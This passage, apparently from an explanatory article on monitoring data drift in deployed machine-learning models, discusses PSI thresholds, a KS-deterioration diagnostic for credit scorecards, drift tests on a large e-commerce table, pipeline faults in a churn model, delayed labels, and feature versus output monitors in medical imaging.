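By convention, analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift and anything above 0.25 as a major one, so the example would count as a moderate shift. But the analyst's choice of bands can change the classification. If the analyst merges the low and middle bands, the PSI drops to 0.054 and the same applicants count as stable. If a band is empty in one period, the PSI is infinite unless the analyst merges bands or adds a small count.

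The thresholds also don't depend on sample size. When nothing has shifted, the PSI for ten bands averages about 9 × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of applicants in the two periods. With 100 applicants in each, the average is 0.18, so chance alone typically produces a "moderate shift". With 100,000 in each, the average is 0.00018, so a PSI of 0.01 would be overwhelming evidence of a change, although it is conventionally classed as stable.

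The PSI also does not measure how much a shift harms the model. In the outbreak example, the share of patients with the symptom rises from 32% to 50%, which gives a PSI of 0.136 whether the model's accuracy is now 80%, 72% or 62%.

### A scorecard's decline, explained in a fixed order

Once lenders know who has defaulted, they can measure how well a scorecard separates defaulters from people who repay. A common measure, also called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov or KS statistic, is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. Unlike in a test for shift, a large gap is good here. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes four steps for investigating a decline:

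1. Resample the loans from both periods to get a 95% interval for the percentage change in KS. Continue only if the whole interval lies below a set limit, such as −20%.
2. Remove products that exist in only one period and reweight the old loans to match the current mix of products. Stop if the remaining decline no longer exceeds the limit.
3. Use a domain classifier to reweight the old loans again, so that their inputs match the current ones. Stop if this explains enough of the decline.
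4. Attribute any decline that still exceeds the limit to the model.

Wang tested the steps only on simulated data. When two products' shares changed from 70:30 to 30:70, KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%, and reweighting by product left a decline of only 1.5%. When a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of the loans, KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the inputs lowered the old KS to 20.7%, so covariate shift explained the fall. When Wang instead weakened the scorecard itself, reweighting made almost no difference, and the steps correctly attributed the decline to the model. The inputs in that simulation had the same distribution in both periods by construction, so the domain classifier's AUROC should have been about 0.5. It was 0.644, perhaps because Wang measured it on the classifier's own training data.

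Wang tried only one order, and the order affects the result, as it does in any sequential split. For example, a lender might have two products with equal default rates and a scorecard that gives only two possible scores, so the overall KS is the average of the products' KS values weighted by their shares. Product A's share falls from 70% to 30% and its KS falls from 60 to 45. Product B's share grows from 30% to 70% and its KS stays at 30. The overall KS falls from 51 to 34.5.

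Adjusting for the mix first lowers the old KS to 39, which leaves a decline of 11.5%. This is within the 20% limit, so the investigation stops. But if the lender first measures the decline at the old mix, KS falls from 51 to 40.5, a decline of 20.6%, and someone would have to examine the model. Wang's order attributes more of the decline to the business mix here, so the scorecard would pass despite losing a quarter of its KS on product A. Checking KS separately for each product would reveal this loss.

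### Many columns in a table of 137.5 million rows

Large online shops have far more data than hospitals, but much of it may be useless for monitoring. Pullu and colleagues examined a table of 137.5 million rows behind the live recommendations of Trendyol, a Turkish e-commerce company. Of its 158 numeric columns, 148 contained only zeros, including those meant to record user actions, carts and clicks. A dashboard that reported the share of stable columns would always have looked healthy, because most of the columns never changed.

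They first checked their code by rerunning some of Rabanser and colleagues' image experiments. The detection rates they obtained differed from the published ones by only three to five percentage points on average, but one 14-point gap for random projections remains unexplained.

The researchers simulated the shift in the Trendyol table. The table had no usable outcome, so they created a label based on how similar products looked, then replaced it in some rows with a label based on how similar their text was. Depending on the scenario, the change was sudden or gradual, or the two labels alternated. The researchers divided the rows into 50 blocks and compared each block with a reference sample, using ten input columns and the label. The table shows averages over eight scenarios, four with a strong change and four with a weak one.

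| Test | Shifted blocks detected | False alarms | Seconds per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, each column | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, random projections | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| MMD, exact | 100% | 98% | 36 |
| MMD, approximate | 40% | 3% | 2.7 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 48% | 10% | 5.5 |

Approximate MMD turns each row into 200 numbers and compares the two samples' averages of those numbers, which avoids comparing every pair of rows. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far values would have to move along random directions to make the two samples match.

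Three of the tests raised an alarm almost everywhere, so their alarms were uninformative. The column-by-column test did so because of identifier columns, one of which had about 5.9 million different values. The reference sample and the blocks came from different parts of the data, and the gap between them was about 0.20 for the identifiers, with or without the simulated change, but only about 0.06 for the label. Removing identifiers or sampling both sides in the same way might fix this, but Pullu and colleagues haven't tested either. Exact MMD also failed, although the same code had reproduced the image results, so a detector that succeeds on a benchmark may not work on a company's own data.

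Approximate MMD detected 80% of shifted blocks in the strong scenarios and none in the weak ones. By the paper's formula, the weak change raised the share of positive labels by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak. With 100,000 reference rows and 2.75 million in each block, that is about four standard errors if the rows are independent, so counting positive labels might have detected the weak change that the more elaborate tests missed.

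One shift in this table was already in the data, not introduced for the test. In block 25, product collections were 19% larger than in the reference sample, and similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower. This block appears to account for every approximate MMD alarm that was counted as false, so those alarms detected a real difference. The cause is uncertain. Pullu and colleagues suggest daytime traffic in one passage and a batch of new collections in another. Daytime traffic seems unlikely, because they ordered the rows by a scrambled identifier, not by time.

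### Faults that look like a change in customers

A shift in the data may come from a change in customers or from a fault in the software that prepares the records. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. The software may instead have failed to match users with their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case their risk hasn't changed.

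The study simulated both events in real subscription data and estimated the model's F1 score without new outcomes. It used importance weighting, which assumes that the customers changed, and a method based on optimal transport, which assumes that only the records changed.

| What changed | Error if F1 is assumed unchanged | Error with importance weighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
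| Listening behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption held, and when both changes occurred together, making no correction worked better than using either method. The study's approach reproduces the known faults in old, labelled data. For example, if 60% of ages are now missing, it deletes ages from the old records until 60% are missing there too, then fills the gaps as the live software does. It then weights the old records to match current customers on the unaffected columns and measures the model's performance on the result. This approach generally gave smaller errors than either correction alone, but it works only if the software logs details such as whether each match succeeded and how old the data were.

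In a twelve-week trial, the researchers introduced five faults into the subscription data and estimated how much repairing each one would help. The size of a fault was a poor guide to which one to repair first. In week 6, a failure to match user profiles affected many customers, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting a wrong mapping of payment types would have helped more. In week 9, the most valuable repair by far was correcting the currency units. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score.

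The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall appeared in the real data even without the added faults. The share of customers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, though the researchers don't know why.

### Waiting for outcomes

The streaming service's model makes its predictions seven days before a subscription expires, and a customer counts as lost only after a further 30 days without renewing. Complete outcomes for week 8 would therefore have arrived in weeks 13 and 14, after the trial had ended.

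Outcomes recorded before the waiting period ends can mislead. A customer who renews can be counted immediately, but one who leaves can't be counted until the full 37 days have passed, so the early outcomes include too high a share of renewals. Loans have a similar problem, because the recent loans with known outcomes are those that ended early. A fair comparison uses only groups of customers whose waiting period is over.

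Hospitals also face long waits for true results. *Control charts* plot a measure such as the error rate over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (2023) considers them unsuitable for breast screening, because they are mostly used where the true result arrives soon after the prediction. The paper compares distributions instead.

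Even labels that arrive quickly can mislead if the hospital keeps drawing them from the old mix of patients. Kore and colleagues describe a case like this. Suppose 8% of a model's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women, and the hospital accepts up to 10% overall. While 90% of patients are men, the overall figure is 9.2%. If the mix reverses, it rises to 18.8%, but a monthly check of 90 men and 10 women will still show about 9.2%. An input test is useful here even though labels are available, because it shows that the hospital's sample is out of date.

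### Alarms that someone can act on

After an alarm, a hospital has to find the cause and decide what to do. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) says this takes close collaboration between the model's developer, healthcare providers, IT staff and statisticians. Few hospitals could repeat that effort for every alarm if most alarms turned out to be harmless.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, show how easily monitoring can raise alarms over harmless changes. They altered the internal features of two chest X-ray networks in directions that the final layer ignores, so the predictions stayed the same. A test on the features raised an alarm in all six cases, while a test on the outputs raised none. They also applied 30 kinds of simulated change to the images, such as blurring or darkening. The feature test raised an alarm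 for 97% of these and the output test for 52%.

The two feature-based measures also predicted the increase in squared error no better than assuming the average increase, while three output-based measures did better. But a feature-based measure ranked best at predicting losses in AUROC and F1. A team therefore has to decide which kind of performance loss matters before it chooses a monitor. Both networks fell short of the researchers' minimum AUROC of 0.75 on these images, so the results may not carry over to models good enough for clinical use.

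Kore and colleagues suggest using an input alarm to trigger the labelling of new cases when labels are too expensive to collect continuously. Each alarm then has a definite response with a known cost. The team can first check the software logs, since a software fault may need a repair rather than a new model, and then label a random sample to see whether errors have increased.
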